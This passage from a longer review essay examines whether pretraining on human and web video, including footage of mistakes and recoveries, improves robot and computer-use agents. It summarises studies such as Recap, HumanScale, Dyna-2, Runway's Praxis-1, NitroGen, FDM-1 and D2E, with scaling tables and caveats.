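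Few studies directly measure what editors remove. *Lotus* (2025) compares 20 long YouTube videos with the short versions their creators published. The long videos averaged 17.9 minutes and the short ones 47.5 seconds, about 4% of the length. Of the short versions, 13 showed only a highlight, and 13 had new audio, mostly new narration over the original footage. Several paired narration from one part of the long video with footage from another, which would mislead a model that treats speech as a label for what is on screen. But this is a small sample of deliberately shortened videos, and the long versions had probably been edited too. Measuring how many failed attempts editing removes would require comparing published videos with their raw footage.

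Cuts and speed changes also distort the footage that remains. If a clip jumps from raw onions to fried ones, a model that learns latent actions may treat the jump as a single large action. If an editor doubles the speed of a clip, a falling spoon appears to accelerate at four times the normal rate.

People do upload videos of funny or dramatic failures. But a clip of a collapsing wedding cake is likely to end soon after the collapse, without showing how the baker recovered. A model could learn from it what to avoid, but not what to do next.

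### Recordings made to show mistakes

Researchers who want footage of mistakes often have to film it themselves. *CaptainCook4D* (2023) explains that earlier datasets with errors mostly showed people assembling objects, which, unlike food, keep their shape and colour, so its team recorded new cooking videos. *EgoOops* (2024) labels several kinds of mistake, including picking up the wrong object and putting it back, and doing a step badly, then noticing and correcting it.

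In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, Loginova and Keller (2026) checked how realistic such collections are by having five people rate 25 videos from each of four egocentric collections. The raters judged that only 51% to 74% of the labelled mistakes would affect the result and that the rest were harmless variations. The mistakes in *EgoOops* looked natural, but most were staged. Loginova and Keller conclude that existing collections contain few mistakes followed by corrections, and that these are labelled inconsistently.

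The researchers also added mistakes to clean recordings. Their software planned an error, rewrote the later steps to fit and used a video generator to make the new clips. In one example, somebody making a latte spills the milk, wipes it up and pours again. Across 50 recordings, the software added 102 mistakes and 27 corrections. The ratio comes from the researchers' assumptions about when people notice errors, so it doesn't measure how often people recover. The videos are meant for systems that detect mistakes. Using them to teach a robot would be risky, because a generated spill is the video generator's prediction of how milk behaves, and such predictions are often wrong.

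### Unedited video and text

Egocentric recordings of ordinary work should contain more real mistakes. Somebody who packs aprons for eight hours will drop a few and pick them up, and nobody has a reason to make the recording entertaining. But *HubEgo-100K* filtered out long stretches without visible hands, which could also remove a search for a dropped screw. Mistakes can also be hard to see. Loginova and Keller point out that the person's hands often hide them, so the only sign is a small change in an object.

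Live streams are also useful, because the streamer can't remove a mistake before the audience sees it. A programmer on a coding stream may spend ten minutes on a bug, try two wrong fixes and then find the right one. The recording includes the whole sequence and usually the programmer's explanation. Live streams of people repairing taps are much less common, so live streams are more useful for training agents that use computers or play games than for training household robots.

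Text is another source of failures and recoveries, because people often choose to write about mistakes. A recipe may include instructions for fixing a sauce that separates, and a repair forum consists largely of posts about what went wrong and what people tried. Such text links a problem to its remedy even when nobody would film either. It is less useful for teaching a robot to correct a slipping grip, because few people could describe in words how their own fingers do this.

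Physical Intelligence also argues that compounding errors are a smaller problem for language models that only produce an answer, because nothing in the outside world changes as they write. That advantage shrinks when a language model works as an agent and each command changes the files it works with next.

### Recap: learning from a robot's own attempts

A robot can also collect footage of mistakes by recording its own. In a 2026 conference talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine noted that most robot-learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations. His company's alternative, Recap, adds corrections and practice. The technical paper *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

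The researchers started with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations and on pictures and text from the web, then trained it further on demonstrations of one task. The robot then attempted the task many times while people recorded whether it succeeded. In some attempts, a person took over by teleoperation when the robot made a mistake. This is similar to DAgger, since the corrections begin in situations that the robot's own actions led to.

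The outcome alone doesn't show which action was to blame. A robot making espresso may fail to fit the coffee holder into the machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle a minute earlier. Recap therefore trains a second model, the value function V, to estimate how many steps remain until success, written as a negative number. The advantage A of a sequence of N actions is

A = (sum of rewards) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

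Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose V estimates that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it estimates 85. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, so the robot is five steps ahead of the first estimate. If a bad grip had raised the estimate to 120, the advantage would be −30. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, labeled as such, and when the robot is in use, the software gives the policy the "good" label so that it produces good actions. Recap labels all human corrections as good.

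Practice and human corrections more than doubled the robot's successes per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks and roughly halved its failure rate. In box assembly, successes per hour doubled after two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. In a narrower test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

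So practice can remove a particular mistake even when nobody shows the robot how to avoid it. But it took over a thousand attempts on one shirt, and people had to judge the results and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot hardly explores and finds new solutions mainly through human help and random variation in its actions. It would have trouble discovering a recovery very different from anything it already does.

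Better pretraining data can prevent some mistakes before practice begins. Physical Intelligence added pretraining data from Weave, a robot maker that uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold laundry. The robot then had 42% fewer runs of two or more missed grasps in a row, and people had to intervene half as often. The added data again came from robots, so the result doesn't show whether human video would have the same effect.

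### Repairing failures with models trained on human video

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested human video directly in *Learning from Failure*. They pretrained a policy, a world model and a value model on about a million samples of people handling objects. The value model estimates how close a situation is to success. They described each action by the wrist's position and angle and how far the hand was closed, to make hands and grippers comparable.

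The robot then spent three hours making about 400 attempts at simple interactions, such as closing a drawer, which helped the world model and value model adapt to its body. The policy also learned from 25 teleoperated demonstrations of each task. Finally, the robot practised each task in two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scene and recorded the outcomes, but didn't correct the robot.

The researchers' method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, works out what the robot should have done in each failed attempt. If the gripper closed beside a sock instead of around it, for example, the software finds a similar moment in a successful attempt and uses it to steer the policy towards several alternative movements. The world model predicts the result of each one, and the value model picks the best, which replaces the mistake in the training data.

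Across seven tasks on two kinds of robot, the average success rate rose from 40% to 81%. On the five tasks where Chen and colleagues compared methods, their method succeeded 85.3% of the time, and Recap without human corrections succeeded 61.3% of the time. They also tried the proposed corrections on the real robot from 30 failed situations. The highest-ranked correction succeeded in 19, the middle-ranked one in 10 and the lowest-ranked one in 1. The models could therefore rank good corrections above bad ones, which many of the world models described earlier could not do.

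The table shows what the video and the practice each contributed on those five tasks. Every version also had the 25 demonstrations per task.

| Human video | Robot practice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 41.3% |
| None | All | 52.0% |
| Half | All | 60.0% |
| All | All | 85.3% |

Neither was enough alone, and together they helped far more than their separate results suggest. Each figure comes from 75 trials, so the gap between the second and third rows could be chance, but the last row is clearly better. A policy trained on human video collected the robot's first 400 attempts, so the second row may also have benefited from video. When the researchers replaced the human video with the same amount of robot data from DROID, the success rate was only 61.3%. They suggest the human video helped more because it showed a wider variety of objects and homes, though the two collections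 also differed in viewpoint and tasks.

This is good evidence for the moderate claim about human video, since the robot needed only a few hours of its own data. It is weaker evidence about internet video, because the human recordings came from research collections such as EgoDex, which show people's hands clearly and often include measured hand positions.

### What the robot still had to find out for itself

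In this experiment, the models learned from human video how objects respond to movements and what progress looks like. The video didn't have to show recoveries, because the robot's own attempts provided examples of failure. Chen and colleagues say that robots' failures are underrepresented in human video, which is one reason they also trained the models on robot attempts.

More video of people making mistakes would only partly fill that gap, because a robot's mistakes depend on its body and change as it learns, and a fixed collection of video can't adapt to those changes. In a task that involved taking a drink out of a microwave, the first round of practice corrected a bad grasp. The robot then got far enough to put the drink in the wrong place, and the second round corrected that.

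Footage of human recoveries might help most with larger mistakes. Chen and colleagues examined 37 failed attempts and found that their method worked mainly when the robot was still close to a successful path. It produced usable corrections for 55% of the frames after a small error but only 24% after a larger one, because it often found no similar moment in a successful attempt. Video of a person dropping a sock behind a drawer and retrieving it would provide such a moment, unless the recovery had been edited out.

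## Whether robots improve as they are trained on more human video

Chen and colleagues' robot did much better with all of their human video than with half of it. That is encouraging, but two amounts of video are too few to establish a trend like the one language-model developers relied on. Potter quotes the AI researcher Nostalgebraist, who traces the current state of AI to the discovery that models "improve steadily and predictably" with more data. Potter also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training sets of language models have doubled in size about every six months since the early 2010s. If pretraining on video can produce general agents as pretraining on text produced language models, robots should improve predictably as developers add more video.

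### Reading a scaling curve

Researchers usually summarise such a trend with one of two formulas, where D is the amount of data and the other letters are constants:

- power law: error = A × D^(−α)
- log-linear law: result = a + b × ln D

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage. Under a log-linear law, each tenfold increase changes the result by the same amount, for example by adding five percentage points to a success rate. A log-linear increase in success rate can't continue indefinitely, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

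*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports that power laws like those for language models also appear when models learn to imitate behaviour or predict an environment. But the constants in these laws depend heavily on choices such as how the tokenizer divides the data. A curve measured on one robot model is therefore a poor guide to how fast another will improve.

Robot studies also differ in their training data and in what they measure. Some use ordinary web video and others use egocentric video made for training, sometimes with the movements of the person's hands added to the frames. Some measure how well the model predicts recorded actions, and others measure how often a robot completes a task. A company that announces "scaling on human video" could mean any combination of these.

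*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, mainly at Physical Intelligence, used the fewest hours of video, 14. *HumanScale*, from a university-led group, used up to 5,000 hours, and much the same group then used 50,000 in *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). Dyna Robotics trained its Dyna-2 model on a million hours, according to the website gmagazine. Two other companies, Runway and Rhoda AI, start from general web video. Runway describes its work in *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), and Rhoda AI's staff discussed theirs in *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, an episode of the RoboPapers podcast.

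| Study | Video | Most hours | Hand movements supplied? | Robot data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | Egocentric, made for the study | 14 | Yes | Large robot pretraining, then similar tasks | Scores on real robots |
| *HumanScale* | Egocentric, mostly from the web | 5,000 | Yes, estimated | 1,500 demonstrations | Prediction error, some robot trials |
| Ma and colleagues | Egocentric, mostly from the web | 50,000 | Yes, mostly estimated | Demonstrations; in one model, also 14,600 hours | Success in simulation and on real robots |
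| Dyna-2 | Egocentric | 1 million | For at least part of it | Up to 10 hours per task | Prediction error, scores on real robots |
| Runway's comparison | Web, third-person | 1,000 | No | Fine-tuning | Distance from target |
| Rhoda AI | Web | Hundreds of years | No | As little as 20 hours per task | Tasks performed |

Apart from the two university-led studies, each row describes a company's own model.

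### Human video against robot recordings

*HumanScale* makes the most direct comparison between human video and robot data. The researchers turned the video generator Wan 2.2 into a world-action model, which predicts future video and the actions that go with it. They trained one version on 5,000 hours of egocentric human video and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from many kinds of robot. Software estimated wrist positions and how far the hands were open in the human video, so that both versions could learn to predict actions in the same form.

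Both versions then learned from 100 robot demonstrations of each of 15 tasks. The researchers measured how far each version's predicted actions were from the real ones in new recordings of those tasks and of 25 others. In the table, lower is better. The figures in the first row are calculated from percentages the researchers give.

| Pretraining after Wan 2.2 | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on the 25 other tasks |
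|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.010 | About 0.027 |
| 100 hours, egocentric | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours, egocentric | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours, robot | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

On the tasks that the robot had practised, both kinds of data helped about equally. On the other tasks, more robot data made no consistent difference, while more human video kept lowering the error, probably because the human video was more varied. The 100-hour human set also contained about 45,000 separate movements, compared with about 8,000 in the 100-hour robot set, because robots are slow and stand idle between attempts. Comparing sets with equal numbers of movements might therefore have given a different result.

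More video reduced the error on the unfamiliar tasks, but with diminishing returns. The first 100 hours produced slightly more than half of the total improvement, and the next 4,900 hours produced the rest. A log-linear law fitted the results well, with each tenfold increase in video lowering the error by about 0.0018. If this trend continued, 5 million hours would lower it to about 0.015.

The researchers also tested a real two-armed robot on three tasks: putting a cup on a coaster, sorting fruit and vegetables, and stamping. With egocentric pretraining, the robot succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones. Without it, the robot succeeded 40% and 0% of the time. These differences are large, but the trials compared the egocentric version only with plain Wan 2.2, so they don't show that human video is better than robot recordings, though a reader of the abstract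 could easily think they do. That claim rests on prediction error, and a policy can predict recordings better and still act worse, as de Haan and colleagues found in Pong.

*HumanScale* supports the moderate claim about egocentric video, because 1,500 demonstrations were enough for the model to control a robot successfully using what it had learned from video. The paper doesn't show that the model would have completed fewer tasks if it had been trained on the same number of hours of robot data instead.

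### From lower error to completed tasks

In their follow-up, Ma and colleagues measured success directly. They pretrained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of egocentric video, gave each the same robot training, and tested them in simulation. In scenes unlike those of the robot demonstrations, success rates rose roughly log-linearly with the hours of video. This trend held for two versions of the model that differed in which parts of the video and actions could influence each other. Models pretrained on more video also did better after the same number of demonstrations, as the moderate claim predicts.

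The model trained on all 50,000 hours succeeded in 92.08% of trials on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, when the test scenes were as tidy as the training scenes, and in 68.88% when the scenes varied at random. On RoboDojo, a harder test, it succeeded in 14.17%. On four real-robot tasks with the tablecloth and lighting changed, success averaged 67.5% with the egocentric pretraining and 2.5% without it.

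Those changes would make little difference to a person, so they are a modest test of generality. They also suggest that the video helps most by keeping the robot from relying on incidental details, such as a particular tablecloth.

Dyna Robotics extended the range to a million hours. It trained a model on each of four nested sets of video, of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. Each set had the same proportion from each source, so the sets differed only in size. The company tested each model's predictions on human video and on recordings from robots that were not in its training data. Then it trained each model on 14 robot tasks, using at most ten hours of robot data per task. The table gives some of the results that gmagazine reproduces from the company's August 2026 report.

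| Hours of video | Error on human data | Error on robot data | Mean robot score | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap | Fetching a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% |

The error on robot data, E, roughly followed a power law in the number of hours D:

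E = 0.306 × D^(−0.0713)

By this formula, ten times as much video cuts the error by about 15%. Halving the error would take about 17,000 times as much, so a company with a million hours of video would need far more than YouTube has. The fit is rough, though, because most of the improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

A small reduction in error can still make a big difference to a robot. While the error fell by about a third, the average score rose from 20% to 53%. Many physical tasks have a threshold. For example, a key that is slightly out of line doesn't go into the lock at all. Nobody could have predicted from the first three models that the fourth would turn the key 90% of the time. Language models have also surprised their developers by improving suddenly on particular tasks while their average performance improved smoothly.

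The bottle-cap task is the closest in these studies to opening a jar. The robot had two dexterous hands and only about ten minutes of demonstrations, so most of the rise from 10% to 50% must have come from the video. This strongly supports the moderate claim about human video.

More video didn't help on every task. The million-hour model was best on nine of the 14 tasks, and performance at fetching a drink stopped improving at 100,000 hours. The last 900,000 hours raised the average by eight points, no more than the 9,000 hours between 1,000 and 10,000 had. Dyna also sells the product it is reporting on. Even after training on each task, an average of 53% is well short of a general agent.

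NVIDIA tested a narrower range, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, in its EgoScale project. The five tasks required nimble fingers. One was to roll up a T-shirt with both hands and put it in a basket. NVIDIA found that performance improved with more human data, and *HumanScale* describes the trend as log-linear. Several groups have found gains from scale with different models and robots, though all used first-person video with tracked hands.

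### How much depends on tracking the hands

Tracking turns a video into something close to action-labelled data. Ma and colleagues describe each hand at each moment with eight numbers: three for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far it is open. They work out the last of these from the distance d between thumb and index finger:

openness = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

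and treat anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. For example, if a closed hand measures 2 centimetres and an open one 10, a gap of 6 centimetres gives 0.5. A robot can use the same eight numbers as commands for its gripper.

The conversion gives the same value, 0.5, to a hand holding a jar 6 centimetres wide and to an empty hand that is about to close, and it does not record force. The estimates can also jump when the hand passes behind something. Ma and colleagues removed stretches with these jumps, along with video in which the hands were out of sight or barely moving, and kept 50,000 of about 104,000 hours.

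Kareer and colleagues didn't try to estimate how far open the human hand was, because they found it too difficult while the hand was holding something. Their robot learned when to close its gripper from robot recordings alone.

If most of the benefit comes from the tracked hands, then plain video is worth much less than these curves suggest. Dyna tested this by keeping 50,000 hours of video with hand movements and adding video without them. The model learned only to predict the next frames of the added video. Its error on unseen robot data changed as follows:

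| Hours of plain video added | Error on robot data | Error on human data, compared with none added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.245 | 101% |
| 10,000 | 0.170 | 103% |
| 50,000 | 0.120 | 104% |

Plain video reduced the robot error by almost two-thirds but didn't improve the model's predictions of human hands, so it seems to have helped the model apply what it knew to a different body. A model that only predicts hand positions may learn just how human hands usually move, while one that also predicts the picture must learn what happens to the objects. That would help with robots because a cup moves in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper pushes it.

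The first 1,000 hours account for over 40% of the improvement, so part of the benefit probably came from predicting video at all, rather than from the amount. Plain video also added less when the model already had plenty of tracked video. Adding 750,000 plain hours to 250,000 tracked hours lowered the error only from 0.10 to 0.084. The plain video lacked hand measurements, but it was still egocentric, showing the work from the worker's own position.

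Some companies avoid the problem by recording people's actions as they use handheld robot grippers. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained a model on 100,000 hours of these recordings from more than 1,700 kinds of setting, then post-trained it on over 7,200 hours of its own robot data. It reports that the error in predicted actions fell steadily with more data and larger models. This shows that steady gains from scale don't require video of bare hands, but this method does require supplying grippers and paying people to record with them.

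### Whether ordinary web video gives the same gains

The collections behind *HumanScale* and *Open-HumanWAM* draw heavily on internet video. About 81% of the 50,000 hours came from *HumanNet*, and Ma and colleagues describe that part as egocentric (first-person) video from the internet. So the steady gains don't depend entirely on recordings from factory workers wearing head cameras. But the selection was strict. A cookery programme filmed from across the kitchen wouldn't qualify, and the filters removed more than half of the first-person footage.

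Runway, best known for its video generator, pretrained models from scratch on between 10 and 1,000 hours of either third-person web video or video of teleoperated robots. It then trained them further for robot control and measured how far from the target the robot left an object. With 1,000 hours of pretraining video, the average distance was 16.1 centimetres for web video and 16.0 for robot video, a difference well within the margin of error for 93 pairs of trials.

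Runway concludes that web video is as good as robot video and that a policy is now limited by the amount of general video it can learn from. The test reasonably supports the first conclusion, which also agrees with the results for familiar tasks in *HumanScale*. That conclusion is encouraging for the use of existing video, since third-person footage is much more common than egocentric footage.

The second part is harder to accept. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the software PyTorch, gives the error with 10 hours of video as about 18 centimetres, a figure read from Runway's graph. A hundred times as much video thus reduced the error by about 2 centimetres, or 1 centimetre for each tenfold increase. If that rate continued to the 90 million hours that Yang and colleagues estimated for YouTube, the error would still be about 11 centimetres, enough to miss a shelf.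 The graph gives no evidence that a larger model would improve much faster, though it might.

The finished Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters and builds on Runway's much larger video models. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 trials on RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark, compared with 28.0% for π₀.₅. After further training on a Google robot, it reached 80.0% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks where an older Google policy scored 52.4%. Both results are good, and the second fits the moderate claim because the model adapted to a robot absent from its earlier training. But the models on a leaderboard differ in size and design as well as in training data, so we can't infer from their ranking how much web video contributed.

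Rhoda AI pretrained its base model on hundreds of years of web video. According to RoboPapers, the model then needs as little as 20 hours of robot data for a complex, multi-step task. Two hundred years is about 1.75 million hours, or nearly 90,000 hours of video for each hour of robot data. If most of that video was necessary, the system would be one of the best examples of the moderate claim for internet video in the strict sense. To find out, the company would have to train models pretrained on much less video with the same 20 hours of robot data and compare their success rates.

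Some systems, such as Large Video Planner, turn generated video into movement. Large Video Planner's plans worked on real robots, which brings it closer to the strong claim than anything that needs new demonstrations for each task. But a single successful model of this kind also can't show how quickly success grows with more video.

### How much robot experience must come first

The study by Kareer and colleagues is less encouraging for anyone who wants to start with video. They tested whether π₀.₅ could learn something from human video that none of its robot recordings showed. People wore a camera on their head and one on each wrist while they repeated a task, and software tracked their hands. This produced five hours of video for egg sorting and three hours for each of three other tasks. The robot's final training used half human video and half robot recordings of the most similar task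 it already knew.

| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task is the most interesting because the robot learned a rule as well as a movement. Without the human video, it could pick up eggs and put them in a carton but chose the carton at random. In another test, the robot had to sort tools into a box and latch the lids. It had seen each movement in robot recordings but the whole sequence only in human video. Adding the human video raised its progress score by 59 percentage points. This closely resembles the ideal case that McCarthy and colleagues describe.

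The robot learned from human video both what to do next and how to move. On the tidying tasks, π₀.₅ first generates a short instruction, then carries it out. When Kareer and colleagues used the video only to train the movements, the model kept generating instructions to pick up a spice bottle long after the robot had done so. When they used the video only to train the instructions, the robot misinterpreted them and sometimes reached for bottles that were already on the tray.

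The researchers then repeated the experiment with different amounts of robot pretraining. Their recordings from the robots they were testing covered a range of tasks and places, and they pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of that range. In a last condition, they used all of it and added recordings from other kinds of robot. The human video gave no benefit at 0% or 25%. It clearly helped at 75% and above, and helped most when the pretraining also covered other robots. On the dresser task, the video still didn't help at 50% and may have done slight harm. On the egg task, more robot pretraining greatly improved robots trained on the human video but made little difference to those trained without it.

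Physical Intelligence attributes the result to how the model represents human and robot recordings. Without robot pretraining, the representations formed two separate groups. As the robot pretraining became more varied, the groups began to overlap, although nobody had trained the model to match them.

The overlap between human and robot data grew in this experiment, although Levine, one of the paper's authors, had argued that it would shrink as models became more powerful. The experiment varied the data rather than the size of the model, so he could still be right about larger models trained on the same data. But the result supports what he told Patel, that a model that already controls robots can learn more from other sources.

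For clearing a table, human video helped roughly as much as seven and a half hours of data that Kareer and colleagues collected on another make of robot arm. Data from the target robot worked better for this task, with a score of 65% compared with 25% for human data alone. For the egg and dresser tasks, human video was almost as good as data from the target robot.

These results fit the weak claim best. Fourteen hours of video added new abilities, but only to a model that had already learned a great deal from robots. The results also provide little evidence about internet video. Kareer and colleagues distinguish their recordings from YouTube videos, since their volunteers repeated each task on purpose and kept their hands in view.

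This seems to conflict with *HumanScale*, which trained a model on human video first and then on a modest amount of robot data. The amount of video may explain the difference, because a model can learn about objects in general from thousands of hours of video but not from three hours of someone tidying a dresser. The starting model may also matter. π₀.₅ grew out of a model trained on text and still pictures, while *HumanScale* started from a video generator that had already learned something about movement. Dyna's results also suggest that the starting model matters. An early version of Dyna-2 succeeded 1.55 times as often as the company's previous model, which was also built on text and pictures, when both had the same pretraining data.

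*Ego4WAM* (2026) reports an intermediate result. Adding human video of a task to only 20 robot demonstrations of it did not produce a useful policy. After pretraining on human video of many tasks, the same demonstrations and video gave success rates of 80% with familiar objects, 80% with new objects and 60% in new scenes. So a model needs broad experience before it can use human video of a particular task, but human video may supply much of that experience. The pretraining also included about 90 hours of robot recordings, which account for some of the improvement, though this is far less robot data than π₀.₅ was pretrained on.

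### Variety, hours and what a robot can do untrained

The variety of the human video also matters. When Ma and colleagues added new tasks and places along with new hours, success rose more steeply than when they added hours from the same tasks and places. *Ego4WAM* likewise found that longer recordings and a wider range of tasks improve different abilities, so neither the number of hours nor the number of tasks alone is a good measure of a collection. A million hours from sewing workers would probably help a household robot less than a million hours from people in many different jobs. This favours internet video, where variety costs nothing extra, although a company can also pay for it.

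Nearly all of the robots described so far had received some training on the task before the test. Ma and colleagues also built a model that could attempt tasks without such training, given a picture of the desired result. When pretrained on 14,600 hours of robot recordings alone, the model succeeded in an average of 20.0% of trials across 20 tasks on real robots. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to the pretraining data raised the average to 30.5%.

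Both models used the same robot data, so the gain came from the human video. But the model with video had trained on more than four times as many hours in total and still failed more than two-thirds of the time. The video supplemented a large amount of robot data rather than replacing it, so the result supports only the weak claim.

If someone shows this model a different picture of the finished arrangement, it changes what it does without further training, which resembles prompting. After post-training, it could even follow a picture taken from a person's point of view. Directing a robot with pictures is closer to how people use language models than teaching it each task by teleoperation. The strong claim would need the same ability in a model that had never learned from robot recordings. Ma and colleagues pretrained their video-only model without robot data, but they had to train it on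 robot demonstrations before it reached the success rates they report.

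## Whether video has produced general agents for computers and games

Computers and games are the easiest test of video pretraining, because an agent can use the same controls as the person it learns from. There are also few controls to learn, since a standard gamepad has only 16 buttons and two sticks. A screen recording shows almost exactly what the person saw, and the tasks don't depend on force or touch, which video doesn't record. If video pretraining failed under these conditions, it would be even less likely to work for physical tasks, such as those in a kitchen.

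### NitroGen and the controllers on screen

VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent, needed an inverse dynamics model to label its videos. For NitroGen, released in January 2026, Magne and colleagues instead read the labels off the controllers that some players display on screen. They collected 71,000 hours of such videos from 818 people and processed them in three steps:

1. Software compared 25 frames of each video with about 300 pictures of controllers to find the one on display.
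2. A model trained on 8 million artificial examples read the buttons and the positions of the sticks.
3. A filter kept only stretches in which the player was doing something at least half the time, because a policy trained on everything did nothing too often.

This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. When the researchers checked the method against recorded inputs, it got the buttons right in 96% of frames and explained 84% of the variation in the sticks' positions. They blacked out the displayed controller during training so that the policy couldn't learn to copy the lit buttons.

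The resulting policy has half a billion parameters, takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. Without further training, it attempted tasks such as boss fights and finding a way to a particular place in ten games of different kinds, and completed some of them. It did about as well in levels that the game generates afresh each time as in fixed levels, which it might have memorised.

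Magne and colleagues tested transfer to an unseen game by leaving it out of pretraining and then training the policy further on it. They compared the result with a policy trained only on that game. Pretraining raised the completion rate by an average of 10% in a dungeon game seen from above and 25% in a 3D role-playing game. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise a completion rate from 40% to 44%. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game.

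NitroGen therefore learned habits that many games share, such as how to fight, but little that helps with a new game's own rules. Gains of this size fit the weak claim. Missing actions can't explain much of the shortfall, since the action labels were fairly accurate. But the model is small, and players can assign their buttons differently, so the same button press can have different effects. NitroGen also can't follow instructions or plan far ahead, and the researchers froze each game while it chose its actions.

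### A model trained on screen recordings

Standard Intelligence went further with FDM-1, a model for general computer use. The company trained it on part of its 11 million hours of screen recordings and did not start from a language model. A separate model labels the recordings with actions. It receives all the frames of a recording, with blanks where the actions should be. It first fills in the actions it predicts with the most confidence, then uses them to infer the harder ones, such as a copy command that becomes apparent only when the person pastes.

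Computer work also requires a longer memory than most games. An engineer designing a part may depend on a choice made an hour ago, while VPT's policy took only the last six seconds of video as input. Standard Intelligence built an encoder that fits an hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, and says that models built on language models use a million tokens for one minute. With this encoder, the full 11 million hours would come to about 6.6 trillion tokens.

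The company's clips show FDM-1 shaping a gear in the 3D design program Blender and finding a bug in a mock banking app. It also steered a real car round a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys, after training on less than an hour of driving data. FDM-1 began with 50% accuracy at predicting whether the driver would press left, right or neither, well above a model with the same encoder but no pretraining on internet video. So something it learned in pretraining carried over from screens to driving, though turning corners is a narrow skill.

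Standard Intelligence also compared training on its automatically labelled video with training on its contractors' recordings, testing each version of the model 5,000 times on each task. The automatically labelled video gave better results on mouse tasks, such as hitting targets and operating menus. On typing and verbal tasks, it improved the model more slowly than the contractors' recordings did. The company suspects that labelling errors caused the slower improvement, which is plausible because one wrong letter spoils a word, while a mouse can take a slightly wrong path and still reach the button.

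FDM-1 is the closest thing to a test of the moderate claim on computers, because it was trained on 275 hours of unlabelled video for every hour from a contractor. But its developer, Standard Intelligence, has reported results only on its own tests and hasn't given success rates for the clips, so we can't tell how reliable the model is. The training data also included transcripts, of which the company has about 1.25 trillion tokens, four times as much text as GPT-3 learned from. It used them mainly to teach the model to follow instructions.

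Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* predicts that video pretraining will lead to superhuman performance on general computer tasks, as happened with language models and coding. It adds that models must also explore and build skills in new environments, so the company doesn't expect video pretraining alone to be enough.

### Whether playing games helps a robot

Recordings of games might also be useful to robots, since a player has to find objects, move around and carry out plans. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 14 people record 335 hours of play in 31 games over a month, including every key press and mouse movement. They trained an inverse dynamics model on recordings from many games and used it to label 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube. They then trained a small model, already pretrained on text and pictures, on the game data and finally on robot demonstrations.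 The table gives its success rates.

| Game data | Simulated arm, all tasks | Simulated arm, long tasks | Simulated navigation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 54.2% | 75.3% | 70% |
| 259 hours of recorded play | 96.6% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 80% |
| The same plus the YouTube video | 92.2% | 87.2% | 83.3% | 80% |

The recorded play helped a great deal with long tasks in simulation. On the real arm, the difference was only three successes in 30 trials. The YouTube video made the simulated arm perform worse but improved navigation, which fits the earlier finding that navigation is an easy case for video. Choi and colleagues think that handling objects depends more on precise labels than on the amount of data.

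A later test suggests how imprecise those labels may have been. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the public version of the labelling model on six games, in steps of a twentieth of a second. It scored 70% for the keyboard and 96% for mouse buttons. But the player presses nothing in most steps, so a model can score well by always predicting no press. When the researchers excluded steps where the player pressed nothing and the model predicted no press, the scores fell to 16% and 26%.

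Shan and colleagues avoided the problem by using only play with recorded inputs, totaling 223 hours from 20 games. Their model, which could already control robots, learned to predict the player's next inputs and what the screen would show over the next second. After the same robot training as before, its success rate in simulation was 90.55%, compared with 85.90% without the game training. It improved on 24 tasks and got worse on ten. Out of 50 attempts at each task, successes at putting two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30, while successes at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24.

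The model trained on games also had more training in total, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the games. In both studies, the robot still needed its own demonstrations, and most of the benefit came from play that somebody had recorded for the purpose. These results support the weak claim, but only a little of that support comes from internet video.

### Agents built on language models

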